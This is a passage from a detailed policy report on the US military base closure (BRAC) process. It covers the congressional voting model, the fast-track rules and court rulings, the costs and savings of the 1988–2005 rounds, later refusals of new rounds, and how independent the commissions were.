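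When the commission publishes its list, three members have a payoff of minus 1.8 and seven have plus 1.2. The three propose rejecting the list and lose by 3 votes to 7. They would prefer to save only their own bases, but the rules do not allow a vote on that.

| Case | Cost of losing a base | Member who loses a base | Member who keeps one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base closes | 6 | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| All ten close | 6 | −2 | No one in this group |
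| Commission closes three | 3 | −1.8 | +1.2 |
| Commission closes six | 3 | −0.6 | +2.4 |

The drop in blame matters before the list exists. If the blame for losing a base were still 6, each member would expect to lose 0.6 from a list of three unknown bases, and nobody would vote to create the commission. Each closure produces 4 in credit across the ten members, so the members as a group gain from closures only if the blame for each is below 4. Once the list is out, the drop no longer affects the result, because the three members who lose bases would vote to reject the list and the other seven would vote to keep it whether the blame were 3 or 6.

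The default makes no difference to the list of three, because seven members would also have voted to approve it, but it matters if the commission names six bases. Six members would then be at minus 0.6 and four at plus 2.4. If the list needed approval, it would fail by 4 votes to 6. Under the BRAC rules, the six can pass a resolution to reject the list, but the President vetoes it and they are one vote short of the seven needed to override him, so the list survives with the support of only four members. Yet before anyone knew which bases were on it, a list of six was worth plus 0.6 to each of the ten.

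The model leaves out side deals, which could change the result. With three closures, the losers would together gain 5.4 if the list fell. They need three more votes for a majority, and each colleague who switched would give up 1.2. The losers could offer favors worth 3.6 on other bills and still come out ahead. With a veto, they would need four colleagues and 4.8 in favors, which is still less than 5.4. A real deal would be harder to arrange because the losers would have to recruit hundreds of members in two chambers within a few weeks and persuade them to trust promises about later votes, while the winners could make counteroffers.

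Real members also do not face equal odds of losing a base. A member with a half-empty base in the middle of a city knows that it is more likely to close, and some members have no base to lose. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, notes that every base had "a designated champion in Congress", but some champions had far more jobs to defend than others. Most importantly, the example assumes without evidence that voters would reduce the blame from 6 to 3 when there is a commission.

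### What the fast-track rules blocked

In Congress, delay usually helps the opponents of a measure. Under BRAC, however, the bases closed when time ran out, so the opponents of a list needed protection from delay.

The drafters removed most of the usual ways to avoid a decision. Once a chamber took up the resolution, it could not turn to other business until it voted, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members could not send the resolution back to committee or ask for a second vote. If one chamber passed its resolution, the other had to vote on that same text, so the two chambers never had to negotiate a joint version.

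The resolution's fixed wording was a major barrier to amendments. The Act did not expressly forbid the Armed Services Committees to amend a resolution, but its special procedure applied only to a resolution with the exact words in the Act. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a resolution would arguably have lost its protected status if a committee had added an exception for one base. It would then have had to compete with other bills for time.

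The fast-track rules did not cover a veto override, which would have gone through each chamber's normal procedure. In the Senate, that usually means unlimited debate. Opponents of a list would have lost their guaranteed vote when they needed the most support and had the least time.

Congress could still pass an ordinary law to save a single base, because one Congress cannot take that power away from the next. But such a bill had no deadline, no guaranteed vote and no protection from a filibuster, and the President could veto it. Before 1988, members had often avoided these obstacles by attaching riders to spending bills that had to pass. They could still do this under the default, but after 1988 they were trying to undo a decision that Congress had already let stand.

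Maine's delegation had once protected Loring by getting money for new buildings there. In 1995 Congress also blocked this tactic by barring the Department from starting construction at bases on that year's list while the process was under way. The ban ended for a base if the commission took it off the list, and for every base if Congress rejected the list. At bases losing only some functions, the ban covered only projects connected with those functions.

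### What the courts decided

Congress could not use the easier method of letting one chamber reject a list, because the Supreme Court had ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Before then, many laws let one chamber cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The House had used this power to overrule an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States. The Court held that the House could not do this alone, because an action with the force of law had to pass both chambers and go to the President. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

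After *Chadha*, Congress could not let the House or the Senate reject a BRAC list by itself, so the drafters had to require a joint resolution, which the President could veto. The lists' strong protection therefore came as much from the Constitution as from Armey's design. This protection made no difference in any chamber that voted, because the resolutions never came close to a majority.

A federal employees' union and a construction company challenged the first round in court, arguing that Congress had given away its power to make laws. The 1988 Act had ordered the Secretary to close bases named in a report that the commission had not yet written. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress can let others fill in the details of a law only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

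In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. United States of America* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that Congress had delegated its power without enough guidance. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci's charter for the commission contained nine criteria, including readiness, cost and the effect on local communities, and the court held that Congress had adopted them by referring to the charter. That was a generous reading, since Carlucci had written the criteria, but the test was easy to pass. The Supreme Court had not struck down a law on these grounds for more than fifty years.

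The union also argued that Congress was interfering with the executive by keeping the power to reject the list. The judges replied that a joint resolution gave Congress no extra power, because the President could veto it like any other bill. They quoted their own 1982 decision in an energy regulation case, which had said that Congress could repeal a regulation by joint resolution. They also refused to review the choice of bases, saying that judges were not equipped to second-guess the military value of a base.

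Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, who had introduced a resolution against the 1991 list, brought the later challenge with others who wanted to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They claimed, among other things, that the commission had kept some information out of the record until its public hearings were over and had held closed meetings with the Navy. The case moved between courts for almost three years. An appeals court twice ruled that judges could examine whether the Department and the commission had followed the Act's procedures.

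In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge, though for different reasons. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that courts can normally review a federal agency's decision only when it is final. The Secretary's and the commission's reports were not final, because no base would close unless the President approved the list. The President's approval was final, but he is not an agency, and the Act let him approve or reject a list for any reason.

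Specter's side had argued that the commission was really making the decision, since the President could only accept or reject the whole list. Rehnquist called this immaterial. He was right about the law, and the President's power to reject the list kept the courts from reviewing the commission's work. But no President ever sent a list back, so the commission's list was final in every round that went to the President.

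Justice David Souter, joined by three others, preferred a different reason. He called the all-or-nothing rule the "linchpin" of the Act. Members of Congress and the President had accepted each closure because of the others that went with it, he argued, and a judge who removed one base would destroy the agreement behind the whole list. Congress had barred itself from removing individual bases to protect that agreement, so it was unlikely to have meant to let judges remove them. He also noted that the Act allowed environmental lawsuits only over how the Department carried out a closure, not over the choice of base, and only within 60 days. Before 1988, opponents had filed environmental lawsuits against almost every choice of a base to close.

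Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with Souter but thought some lawsuits remained possible. For example, someone who sued in time might still get a court to open a closed commission meeting, since that would not remove a base from the list. Watson (2005), in *The Availability of Judicial Review Regarding Military Base Closures and Realignments*, doubted that Blackmun's view was consistent with Rehnquist's. He told Congress that judges would probably let a round continue even if the Department, the commission or the President had broken the Act's rules.

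The 2005 round showed how a lawsuit could remove an item from a package. A federal judge in Connecticut blocked the commission's plan to move aircraft from the state's Air National Guard. On September 8, the day the commission reported, its chairman, Anthony Principi, told President Bush to treat that part as withdrawn, and to put it back if a higher court lifted the order. An appeals court suspended the order the next day, and Bush approved the whole list. If the order had lasted another week, a single judge would have taken an item off the finished list, which neither the President nor Congress could have done.

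### Why a bad item stays on the list

The all-or-nothing vote prevented members from correcting mistakes as well as from rescuing their own bases. James Moran, a Democrat from northern Virginia, told the House in 2005 that the list would displace almost 23,000 people in his district. Many worked for defense agencies in office buildings that did not meet new security standards. Moran thought the standards made no sense in a city and that other federal agencies with similar risks followed different ones. He also feared that many of the most skilled staff would resign instead of moving. He may have been wrong, and he had jobs to protect. But the House could not consider those moves separately, so to oppose them he had to ask it to reject every closure in the country.

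Ray LaHood of Illinois, who sponsored the resolution, complained that much of the promised savings came from the salaries of military personnel who would stay on the payroll at another base. For some of the Air Force's recommendations, he said, those salaries made up 90% of the savings. With an ordinary bill, members could have proposed dropping those recommendations and keeping the rest. LaHood could only argue that such sweeping changes needed "more than just one up or down vote".

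In the invented example, the seven members who keep their bases gain 1.2 each when the commission closes three bases. If the commission adds a move that saves nothing and leaves every member worse off by 1, the seven still gain 0.2 each, so they still vote to keep the list. In general, a package can include bad items as long as its supporters lose less from them than they gain from the rest, so a longer list of good closures leaves room for bigger mistakes.

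For the same reason, a large majority for a list is little evidence of what members thought about any particular base on it. Members who voted to keep the 2005 list showed only that they preferred all of it to none of it. Hefley voted to keep it even though he said that the commission's instructions for a naval air station in Virginia had raised doubts about the credibility of the process.

Mistakes had to be corrected before the list reached Congress, while the commission could still drop an item or the President could still send the whole list back. After that, nobody in the process could remove an individual item. Cathy McMorris, a Washington Republican on the Armed Services Committee, thought the list was mostly sound but objected to moving eight refueling aircraft away from Fairchild Air Force Base, and wrote that she hoped the Department would reconsider. Once the 45 days ran out, the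 law required the Department to move the aircraft.

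## Agreeing on the goal before the list is known

Congress had to pass a law authorizing a round before a commission could draw up a list, so nobody yet knew which bases would close. The 1990 Act committed Congress to three lists, and the Secretary published the last one more than four years later. Congress authorized the 2005 round in 2001, over three years before the Secretary named any bases.

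### Voting behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked readers to imagine choosing the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would choose fair rules, because any of them might turn out to be the worst off. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule uses the term more broadly, for any rule that suppresses self-interest by leaving decision-makers uncertain who will gain or lose.

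Unlike Rawls's imaginary citizens, who do not know who they are, members of Congress knew which districts they represented, but they did not know which bases a commission would pick. A member in that position had no particular closure to fight and could not form an alliance with the other members who would lose bases, because nobody knew yet who they were. All ten members of the invented legislature voted to create a commission, and three turned against the result once they saw its list.

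Members could partly predict which bases would be listed. A member whose base had appeared on Cheney's 1990 list could guess that it would be at risk again in 1991. The Act required the Department to ignore whether a base had come up before, but this did not change whether the military needed the base. Authorizing three rounds in one law made guessing harder, since few members in 1990 could have predicted what the Navy would need in 1995.

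Uncertainty about which bases would close was not enough to win a vote, either. Armey's bill lost by seven votes in 1987, and Congress has turned down six requests for a new round since 2012, all before any list existed. Members must have had other reasons to authorize closures in 1988, 1990 and 2001. One was the independent commission, whose members Congress already knew in 1988. Another was agreement about what the closures were for.

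### Surplus, force plan and criteria

To authorize closures without seeing the list, members of Congress first had to accept that the military owned more bases than it needed. *An Exposé on Base Realignment*, a paper on the Air University website, traces the 1988 compromise to the Defense Secretary's argument that the services could no longer support their surplus bases and needed the money for people and equipment.

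Congress required the Defense Secretary to certify in writing that the 2005 round was needed. Donald Rumsfeld did so in March 2004, estimating that about 24% of the Department's capacity was excess. GAO found that he had generally met the legal requirements, but that weaknesses in the analysis made it hard to project the total excess across the Department. Congress had authorized the round more than two years earlier, so the certification served as a check on a decision it had already made.

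The force plan set out what the remaining bases had to hold. Rumsfeld sent Congress the 20-year plan in March 2004 and revised it a year later, two months before he published his list. The revision affected at least one study, in which officials recalculated the ship repair workload and decided that one of two smaller shipyards, at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii or Portsmouth in Maine, could close. The Navy proposed closing Portsmouth, but the commission rejected the proposal. Other groups concluded that the revision made no difference to their work.

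The selection criteria ranked the reasons for keeping or closing a base. In the 1991, 1993 and 1995 rounds, the Department put military value first by policy. The 2001 law required this. The Department published its final criteria in February 2004, a month before the certificate and the force plan. Later that year Congress wrote them into the statute with minor changes, including a requirement to consider whether a base could absorb a surge of forces. The criteria also gave new weight to land that troops could use as a staging area for defending the United States.

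Ranking military value above savings protects a useful base even when closing it would save a lot. It also lets the Department justify a move that loses money. The criteria rank broad considerations but don't specify how to measure them. Each service, and each of the seven groups studying functions the services shared, chose its own measures of military value. Rumsfeld estimated that they collected 25 million pieces of data.

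The criteria therefore limited the arguments the Department could make but left it free to pursue very different aims. The eight criteria used in 1995 were almost the same as the eight used in 2005, yet the resulting lists had little in common.

### 1988 to 1995: shedding surplus bases

In the first four rounds, members could take the aim for granted. Defense budgets were falling and the forces were shrinking, so the Department needed fewer bases and wanted to stop paying for the rest. Before the 1995 round, the Deputy Secretary set a target of cutting at least 15% of the Department's base structure, measured by what it would cost to replace rather than by how much closing it would save.

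The lists matched the goal. GAO counts 97 major closures in the four rounds, one fewer than the Congressional Research Service counts. The Department proposed only four actions in those rounds that it did not expect to save money within 20 years. Carrying out the lists cost about $25 billion, and less than $7 billion of that went to construction, because closing a base mostly meant moving people into existing space.

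The savings were large but hard to measure. GAO reported in January 2005 that the first four rounds had saved an estimated $28.9 billion, after costs, by the end of fiscal year 2003. The Department expected them to save about $7 billion a year after that. These figures represent money the Department would probably have spent if the bases had stayed open, so nobody can check them against spending records. They depend on assumptions from the early 1990s about the cost of running bases that no longer exist.

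The auditors thought the savings were real and substantial but the estimates imprecise. The services had not updated them regularly, even though GAO had complained about this before. The total also left out some costs, including $1.9 billion that the Department and other agencies had spent to help communities redevelop the land. Cleaning up closed bases had cost $8.3 billion by 2003, and the Department expected to spend another $3.6 billion, or more if it found further contamination or unexploded shells.

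Even if these doubts are justified, the rounds saved money. At half the estimated $7 billion a year, the savings would still have covered the full $25 billion cost within about eight years. Dorothy Robyn, the deputy under secretary of defense in charge of installations, told Congress in 2012 that the early rounds had paid for themselves in two to three years, but she was asking for a new round and had a reason to present the old ones favorably.

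Political support for the process weakened before its financial results did. Kenneth Mayer, in *The Limits of Delegation*, judges that the process worked well at least until the 1995 round. The dispute over Clinton's handling of that year's closure list was one reason Congress did not authorize another round until 2001.

### 2005: reorganizing the forces

Rumsfeld told Congress in 2001 that another round would save money every year, which the Department could spend on other defense programs. Congress authorized the round that year. By the time the Department drew up its list, saving money had become a lower priority than "transformation" (reshaping bases to suit new kinds of units and threats) and "jointness" (getting the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to share facilities).

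Circumstances had also changed. The country was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, defense budgets were growing, and the Department needed room for about 70,000 service members it planned to bring home from overseas. The resulting list affected more than 800 sites and called for moving about 125,000 people, but it included only 24 major closures.

GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) shows that one-time costs for the round rose 67%, from the commission's estimate of $21 billion to $35.1 billion in the Department's final budget request. Part of the increase was inflation. In constant 2005 dollars, costs rose 53%, to $32.2 billion. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service mistakenly presented the 67% as the amount by which the Department had overestimated its savings.

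The expected savings shrank as well. GAO's main measure is net present value, which is 20 years of savings minus the up-front costs, with later dollars counted as worth less than earlier ones. The commission had expected a net gain of $35.6 billion by 2025, but GAO put it at $9.9 billion, 72% less. Expected annual savings fell much less, from $4.2 billion to $3.8 billion, so most of the drop came from higher up-front spending.

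| | 1988–1995 (four rounds) | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Major closures | 97 | 24 |
| All closures and realignments | 387 | 813 |
| One-time costs | About $25 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Construction | Under $7 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Expected annual savings | About $7 billion | $3.8 billion |

The comparison in the table is rough because the dollar figures come from different years and the Department did not define a major base the same way each time. But the construction figures differ by far more than either problem could explain.

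Construction accounted for most of the overrun. The Department had assumed that the receiving bases had enough room in decent buildings, but often they did not. Its cost model, which it had used since 1988, relied on standard averages to compare options and was never meant to produce a budget. For one recommendation, the estimated cost of information technology was nearly $31 million and the actual cost was more than $190 million. Fourteen of the 182 recommendations produced 72% of the increase.

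Congress caused some of the cost increase. The commission had expected moving the Walter Reed Army Medical Center to cost $989 million. In 2008, after reports of poor care for wounded soldiers, Congress said the new hospitals should be "world-class", and the final cost was $2.7 billion. The patients presumably benefited, but members who let the list stand in 2005 could not have known they were also agreeing to the higher standard and its cost.

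The Department had forecast savings of nearly $50 billion over 20 years, but its figures looked doubtful from the start. In July 2005 GAO found that 47% of the annual savings came from eliminating jobs held by military personnel, most of whom would stay on the payroll and do other work. This supports LaHood's complaint in the House. The commission agreed that some of the savings were not savings "in the commonly understood sense of the term".

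#### Packages inside the package

In the 2005 list, the Department also often combined several moves into one recommendation and gave the commission a single set of figures, which made it harder to see which moves were worth making. For example, it combined moving the Army Materiel Command from Virginia to Alabama, which would take more than 100 years to pay for itself, with moving other Army offices onto a base in Texas, which would pay for itself in three years. Together the moves appeared to save $123 million over 20 years.

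Some combinations made sense, because closing a base means moving everything on it elsewhere. But GAO found that one planning group had merged separate proposals in eight of its 21 recommendations, and that seven of those mergers hid moves that would take more than a decade to pay off. The Department gave the commission more detailed calculations, but the commission's staff said that separating the parts was slow and not always possible. The staff also lost time because the Department took a month to check its supporting data for secrets, and the commission had less than four months in total.

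Members of Congress therefore voted on a single list made up of smaller packages. Neither the commission nor the President had complete information about what some of the individual moves would cost, which made it hard for them to find mistakes they could still correct.

The commission also attached conditions to some recommendations. It let the Air Force look for a new mission for Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, and it set conditions for Oceana, the Virginia naval air station whose treatment Hefley had criticized. Nobody expected to know the outcomes before November 9, 2005, when the list became binding. Not knowing the list had helped members of Congress agree to a round in 2001, but in 2005 they were supposed to judge a finished list and still did not know what it would mean for these bases.

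#### How much the change of aim explains

The commission approved 30 recommendations that it expected to cost more than they would save over 20 years, compared with four such proposals in all earlier rounds. By 2012, 75 of the 182 recommendations were expected to lose money. The most expensive brought Army units back from overseas and stationed them at Fort Bliss in Texas and other posts, at an expected net cost of $7.8 billion.

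The Department reasonably justified these moves by their military value. Returning soldiers needed barracks and training land whether or not there was a round, so the Department would have spent some of this money anyway. Robyn called the 2005 round a poor guide to what another round would save, because its purpose had been to reorganize the forces. GAO's calculation does not include the gains in readiness, and nobody has put a dollar value on them.

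The round is hard to judge even by its own goals, because the Department set no target for cutting excess capacity, although it had just told Congress that 24% was surplus. It expected to shed about 5% of its infrastructure, lowered that estimate to about 3% after the commission's changes, and then did not check whether it had met it. It also planned to leave 12 million square feet of rented offices but did not track whether it did, and in some cases it moved other staff into the empty space.

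GAO recommended setting a target in any future round. The Department objected that this would put cutting capacity ahead of military value. GAO replied that the Department could rank bases by military value and still decide how many to keep, roughly as it had done in 1995.

The change of aim does not fully explain the cost of the 2005 round, which differed from earlier rounds in many other ways. Wartime growth, rising construction prices and poor estimates would have raised the cost of almost any list. But many of the most expensive recommendations existed only because the Department was using the round to reorganize. Members could not have known in 2001 how far the reorganization would go, because the law they passed put military value first and barely specified what the Department could do on that basis.

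The overruns came too late to affect the House's vote on the list. Their political effect fell on the next request.

### Six requests and six refusals

In March 2012 the Department asked Congress for new rounds in 2013 and 2015. The forces were shrinking after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, much as they had after the Cold War, and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned that surplus buildings would take money away from training. Congress refused this request and the five annual requests that followed.

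According to Christopher Carnduff, an Air Force major who argued for a new round, members who opposed one usually said that earlier rounds had not saved as much as the Department promised and that it was the wrong time to close bases. He replied that the first four rounds had saved billions and that even the 2005 round was saving about $3 billion a year. This fairly answers the claim that closures do not save money, but it leaves open whether the Department could be trusted to use a round for closures.

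The Department tried to settle that question in advance. It promised an "efficiency-focused" round like those of 1993 and 1995 and estimated that the round would save about $2 billion a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also proposed legal language to restrict moves that would not save money within 20 years and favor those that would pay off within five.

A 20-year test would not necessarily have stopped the costly moves of 2005. The Army Materiel Command's move would have passed as part of its combined recommendation, which appeared to save money. The test would also have relied on the same kind of estimates that had proved wrong. Lucian Niemeyer, the assistant defense secretary for installations in 2018, conceded that the Department had deliberately used the 2005 round to rebuild its facilities, and that the BRAC law had limited Congress's oversight of the cost.

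#### The dispute over surplus

The Department also had to convince Congress that it still had too many bases. An interim report in April 2016 estimated the surplus at 22%, measured against the forces planned for 2019. The final report, in October 2017, estimated it at 19%, measured against the forces of 2012. The Army had 29% more infrastructure than it needed, the Air Force 28% and the Navy 6%. A later Congressional Research Service report gave 22% as the 2017 figure, which explains why both numbers are cited.

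Both estimates used 1989 as their baseline, and critics objected that the Cold War was a poor standard for what the military needs now. The military already had a surplus in 1989, since the first commission had just found 145 bases to close or realign, so a comparison with that year would understate today's surplus. But modern units may need more space than their predecessors did, which would make the estimates too high. GAO concluded in 2018 that the analysis was not accurate enough to give Congress a reasonable estimate.

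Publishing the figures by service also let members with Army and Air Force bases infer that a new round would probably fall mostly on them. The Department had to show where the surplus was to prove that it existed, but this revealed part of what a vote before the list is supposed to conceal.

The Department then changed its method and became less sure. In its 2020 report, it gave no overall percentage. It said that the Army and Air Force had some excess space, while the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little. It gave the example of a post with 14 battalions, each in a headquarters building that is 20% empty. The spare space adds up to nearly three headquarters, but no single building has room for another battalion.

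In January 2025 the Department told Congress that the active Army had about two million square feet more than it needed in some places and about two million less in others. A commission could still move units together and close the bases left empty, but that would require new construction, which made the 2005 round so expensive. By 2025 the services were planning to deal with the problem mainly through demolition and consolidation.

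#### Bans and volunteers

Besides refusing to authorize a new round, Congress regularly prohibited one in its annual defense laws. The fiscal year 2019 spending law, for example, barred the Department from using money to "propose, plan for, or execute" a round, even though the Department had not requested one that year. In 2017, members of both chambers had introduced bills to authorize a round, but none became law.

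Congress tried one alternative in a 2018 law that allows a governor to recommend closing a base in their state, with the support of local governments and a plan for reusing the land. The Defense Secretary has a year to respond. If he agrees, he must certify that the savings will exceed the costs within five years of finishing the work, and wait 90 days after reporting to Congress. The law caps total spending at $2 billion and expires at the end of fiscal year 2029.

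This reverses the BRAC procedure. The closure starts with a named base, and the politician who proposes it represents the people who will lose the jobs. Taxpayers across the country share the savings. A governor might still volunteer a base if its land were worth more to the state than its payroll. None had done so by April 2019, and the Department said it did not intend to use the law.

### Where things stood in 2026

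The BRAC account still receives money every year, mainly to clean up and look after bases closed in earlier rounds. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, gave it $460 million, $50 million more than the President requested. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), a summary of the law's main provisions on bases and housing, lists no new round. The law requires each military department to write a 20-year plan for improving its infrastructure and lets the Defense Department make grants to communities for demolition.

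Keeping so many buildings is still expensive. The Department estimated its backlog of repairs and maintenance at $278 billion in 2025. That is more than four times the $64.5 billion it had spent on all five BRAC rounds by the end of fiscal year 2020, which was about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. The Department says those rounds save about $12 billion a year. When GAO examined this figure in 2022, it thought the underlying estimates were probably no longer valid, and the Department admitted its records were incomplete.

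In August 2026 the Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked for a different power. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* that it wants to sell property directly, largely bypassing the agency that normally disposes of federal real estate. It could sell facilities it still needed and rent them back for up to 50 years. The Secretary would have to certify that a sale was in the country's interest and notify the defense committees at least 14 days before completing it. The authority would last five years.

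The 1977 law would presumably still apply if the Department closed a large base rather than just selling property. But the proposal, as Bennet describes it, has none of the steps that Congress used to limit the Department's discretion over closures. It includes no force plan, public criteria or independent commission, and members would learn about sales one at a time. A member whose district contained a threatened site would have two weeks to object, and few ways to do so except an ordinary bill or a threat over something else the Department wanted.

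The Department would also gain from each sale, so it would have a reason to look for the highest bidder. The proceeds would go into a new account, which the Secretary could spend on barracks and ports, weapons, border operations, AI data centers, or Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program. After a BRAC closure, by contrast, the Secretary could give the land away to help replace the lost jobs.

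## How independent the commissions were

Congress and the Defense Department did not trust each other to choose which bases to close or realign, and each BRAC commission worked between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* calls the process a compromise in which the two branches shared power and an outside body mediated.

A commission's independence depended on who appointed its members, who supplied their data, who could change the list, and who carried it out. A commission could be independent in some of these respects but not others. Impartial commissioners still relied on the Pentagon's figures, and even when nobody could amend the list, the Department could still fail to carry it out in the six years it had.

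### Appointing the commissioners

Defense Secretary Carlucci appointed all twelve members of the 1988 commission, which normally worked in secret. It recommended closing the Army's Fort Dix in New Jersey, and at hearings in early 1989 the state's members of Congress attacked its methods. Representative Chris Smith said nobody from the commission had visited the post, and Senator Bill Bradley said it had refused to submit its documents for outside review. The members were defending a local base, but Congress acted on complaints like these. Air Force colonel Stephen Schwalbe reports in *An Exposé on Base Realignment and Closure Commissions* that Congress also thought the Defense Department had too many people on the commission and its staff.

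The 1990 Act gave the choice of commissioners to the President and the Senate. It also limited the commission's use of Pentagon personnel, according to Mayer's Cato Institute article. The President only had to consult congressional leaders about most of the seats, so the Senate's vote was the stronger check.

Senate confirmation failed as a check in 2005. Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi placed a hold on the nomination of the commission's chairman, which let him delay the vote. President Bush then appointed the chairman while Congress was in recess, when the Constitution lets a President fill posts temporarily without the Senate. Roll Call's *First the BRAC List, Then the Recriminations* (2005) takes this account from the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, which was mocking Lott because the Pentagon had just put the naval station in his home town on its list. The committee had a motive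 to make him look weak, but the appointment it described was public. By bypassing the Senate, Bush stopped one senator from obstructing the round, which protected the commission from Congress but made it less independent of the President.

Doubts about individual commissioners also persisted. James Courter, who chaired the 1991 and 1993 commissions, had represented New Jersey in the House. The 1991 commission reversed the decision to close Fort Dix, in New Jersey. In 1993 the Air Force needed only one of two transport bases in the Northeast. It proposed keeping Plattsburgh, in upstate New York, and closing McGuire, which adjoins Fort Dix. McGuire lay under the crowded air corridor between New York and Philadelphia, and its runways and buildings needed major work. The commission kept McGuire and closed Plattsburgh.

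Richard Bernardi, a professor at the State University of New York whose study Schwalbe summarizes, objected to how the commission had reached this result. It had compared how often aircraft took off on time instead of how much air traffic each base handled. At the last minute, Courter had made location the most important criterion. Bernardi concluded only that Courter, a former New Jersey congressman, might not look independent when judging a New Jersey base. Bernardi worked for the state that lost, and his evidence does not show why the other commissioners went along.

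A commissioner with local loyalties had only one of eight or nine votes. In 1991, 57 of the commissioners' 76 votes were unanimous, so no faction decided the outcome on most questions. Appointees also did not have to favor closures. Representative James Hansen of Utah said in 2001 that the House would "hang tough" against a new round. SourceWatch's *Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* lists him as a member of the commission that ran that round in 2005.

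### Supplying the data

The commissions never controlled the data on each base, which the Defense Department gathered and its officials certified. After 1988, commissioners also got information from public hearings, site visits and the GAO's audits. The 1991 commission held 29 hearings, and at least one member visited every base on the list. The 1993 commission held 33 hearings and visited 125 sites, and the 1995 commission held 16 hearings and visited 167 sites.

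A commissioner on a visit could see that a hangar was half empty, but the commission needed the Department's estimates, or someone able to challenge them, to know what moving the hangar's work elsewhere would cost. In July 2005 it called GAO to testify on whether the Department had chosen its bases by a logical and reasoned process. GAO had just challenged the Department's counting of military pay as savings, and the commission adopted much of that criticism. GAO's audit was independent, but it covered only choices the Department had already made.

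The services also shaped the choices before the commissions saw them. Mayer reports that each service resisted closures that would have moved its work to another service's site, and that critics accused the services of supplying inadequate data, sometimes late. Schwalbe, drawing on the political scientist David Sorenson, says that the service secretaries agreed in 1990 to shrink at similar rates over three rounds, with the Air Force going first. The Air Force did lose the most bases in 1991, the Navy in 1993 and the Army in 1995. If the secretaries had settled the shares in advance, the commissions were reviewing which bases each service should close but not the more important question of how much each service should give up.

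The Defense Department also kept poor records. When Congress asked in 1997 for an accounting of the first four rounds, the Department could not find some of the original cost and savings estimates it had given the commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The commissioners had based their decisions on those estimates.

Hiebert's doctoral dissertation lists the changes that the 2005 commissioners proposed to the President. They wanted the Secretary to release his supporting data within seven days of sending the list, and they wanted the commission to have up to seven months to review it instead of four, with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. The commission had been unable to compel the Department to hand over evidence, even though the Department was the main source of it.

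### Changing the Pentagon's list

The commissions accepted most of what the Pentagon proposed. In the earlier rounds they agreed with about 85% of its proposals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Skirmishes in the Battle of the Bases*. The 2005 commission approved only 63% of the recommendations unchanged, but 86% including those it amended.

A high rate of agreement does not settle whether the commissions were too deferential. The law had them start from the Secretary's list and change it only for substantial deviations, and the Department could have left off bases it expected a commission to reject. The commissions' decisions on large bases are clearer evidence. In 2005 the Pentagon proposed closing Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico and Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC’s Long, Hard Slog* records that the commission saved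 both after a frantic political campaign. The commission also kept Portsmouth Naval Shipyard open. The commissioners may have responded to the campaigns, or they may simply have disagreed with the Pentagon about military value.

In the 2005 round, seven of the nine commissioners had to agree to add a base to the closure list, and the Secretary of Defense had a right to testify on the addition. These rules protected towns from unexpected closures, but they also made the commission less independent of the Pentagon, because a base that it had left off the list was very likely to stay off.

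Towns spent money to influence the commissioners. Local governments and community groups in southern California spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the 1995 round, according to Mayer. Long Beach and Los Angeles spent at least $230,000 defending the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, which closed anyway. San Diego budgeted $200,000 to keep its bases off the list. These sums were small compared with the payroll of a large base, so spending them could make sense even if the odds were poor. The totals don't show whether the spending changed any decisions.

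A more promising method for members of Congress was to improve a base before the Pentagon judged it. Government Executive's *BRAC Breakdown* (2005) describes members competing for funds to strengthen their bases in the years before the 2005 round. Voters also expected them to use their committee seats. In 2004 an opponent attacked Tom Allen, a Maine Democrat, for leaving the Armed Services Committee while two naval bases in the state were at risk. One of the bases, Portsmouth, stayed open without him on the committee.

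### Testing for political influence

If politics decided which bases closed, the losses should have fallen more heavily on one party or on members with little power. The losses in the BRAC rounds were less lopsided by party than the accusations of bias suggested.

In 1991 Representative Patricia Schroeder said that 19 of the 21 major bases due to close were in Democratic districts. Schwalbe, in *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures*, counts 17 Democratic districts and seven Republican ones. Democrats held about three-fifths of the House, so an even spread would have made 14 or 15 of the 24 districts Democratic. The two or three extra could easily be due to chance. In 1995, when Republicans had a narrow majority, the split was 12 Democratic districts to 10 Republican.

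The evidence on committee seats is harder to dismiss. Marcia Whicker and Nicholas Giannatasio of Rutgers University tested whether measures of the power and ideology of each state's congressional delegation were related to the closures of 1991 and 1993. Only the number of House members a state had on the Armed Services, Appropriations and Budget committees was statistically significant, and it was highly significant. Schwalbe, who reports the result, gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. If states with more committee members lost fewer bases, that would suggest the members protected them, but if those states lost more, the more likely reason is that members from states with many bases seek those committees.

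In *The impact of political factors on military base closures*, Beaulier, Hall and Lynch (2011) reached a different answer for the 2005 round, finding no evidence of political influence on closings. This fits with the stricter rules Congress had written for that round. It does not prove that politics played no part, because the round closed only about two dozen major bases, and a modest advantage for well-connected members of Congress would be hard to distinguish from chance.

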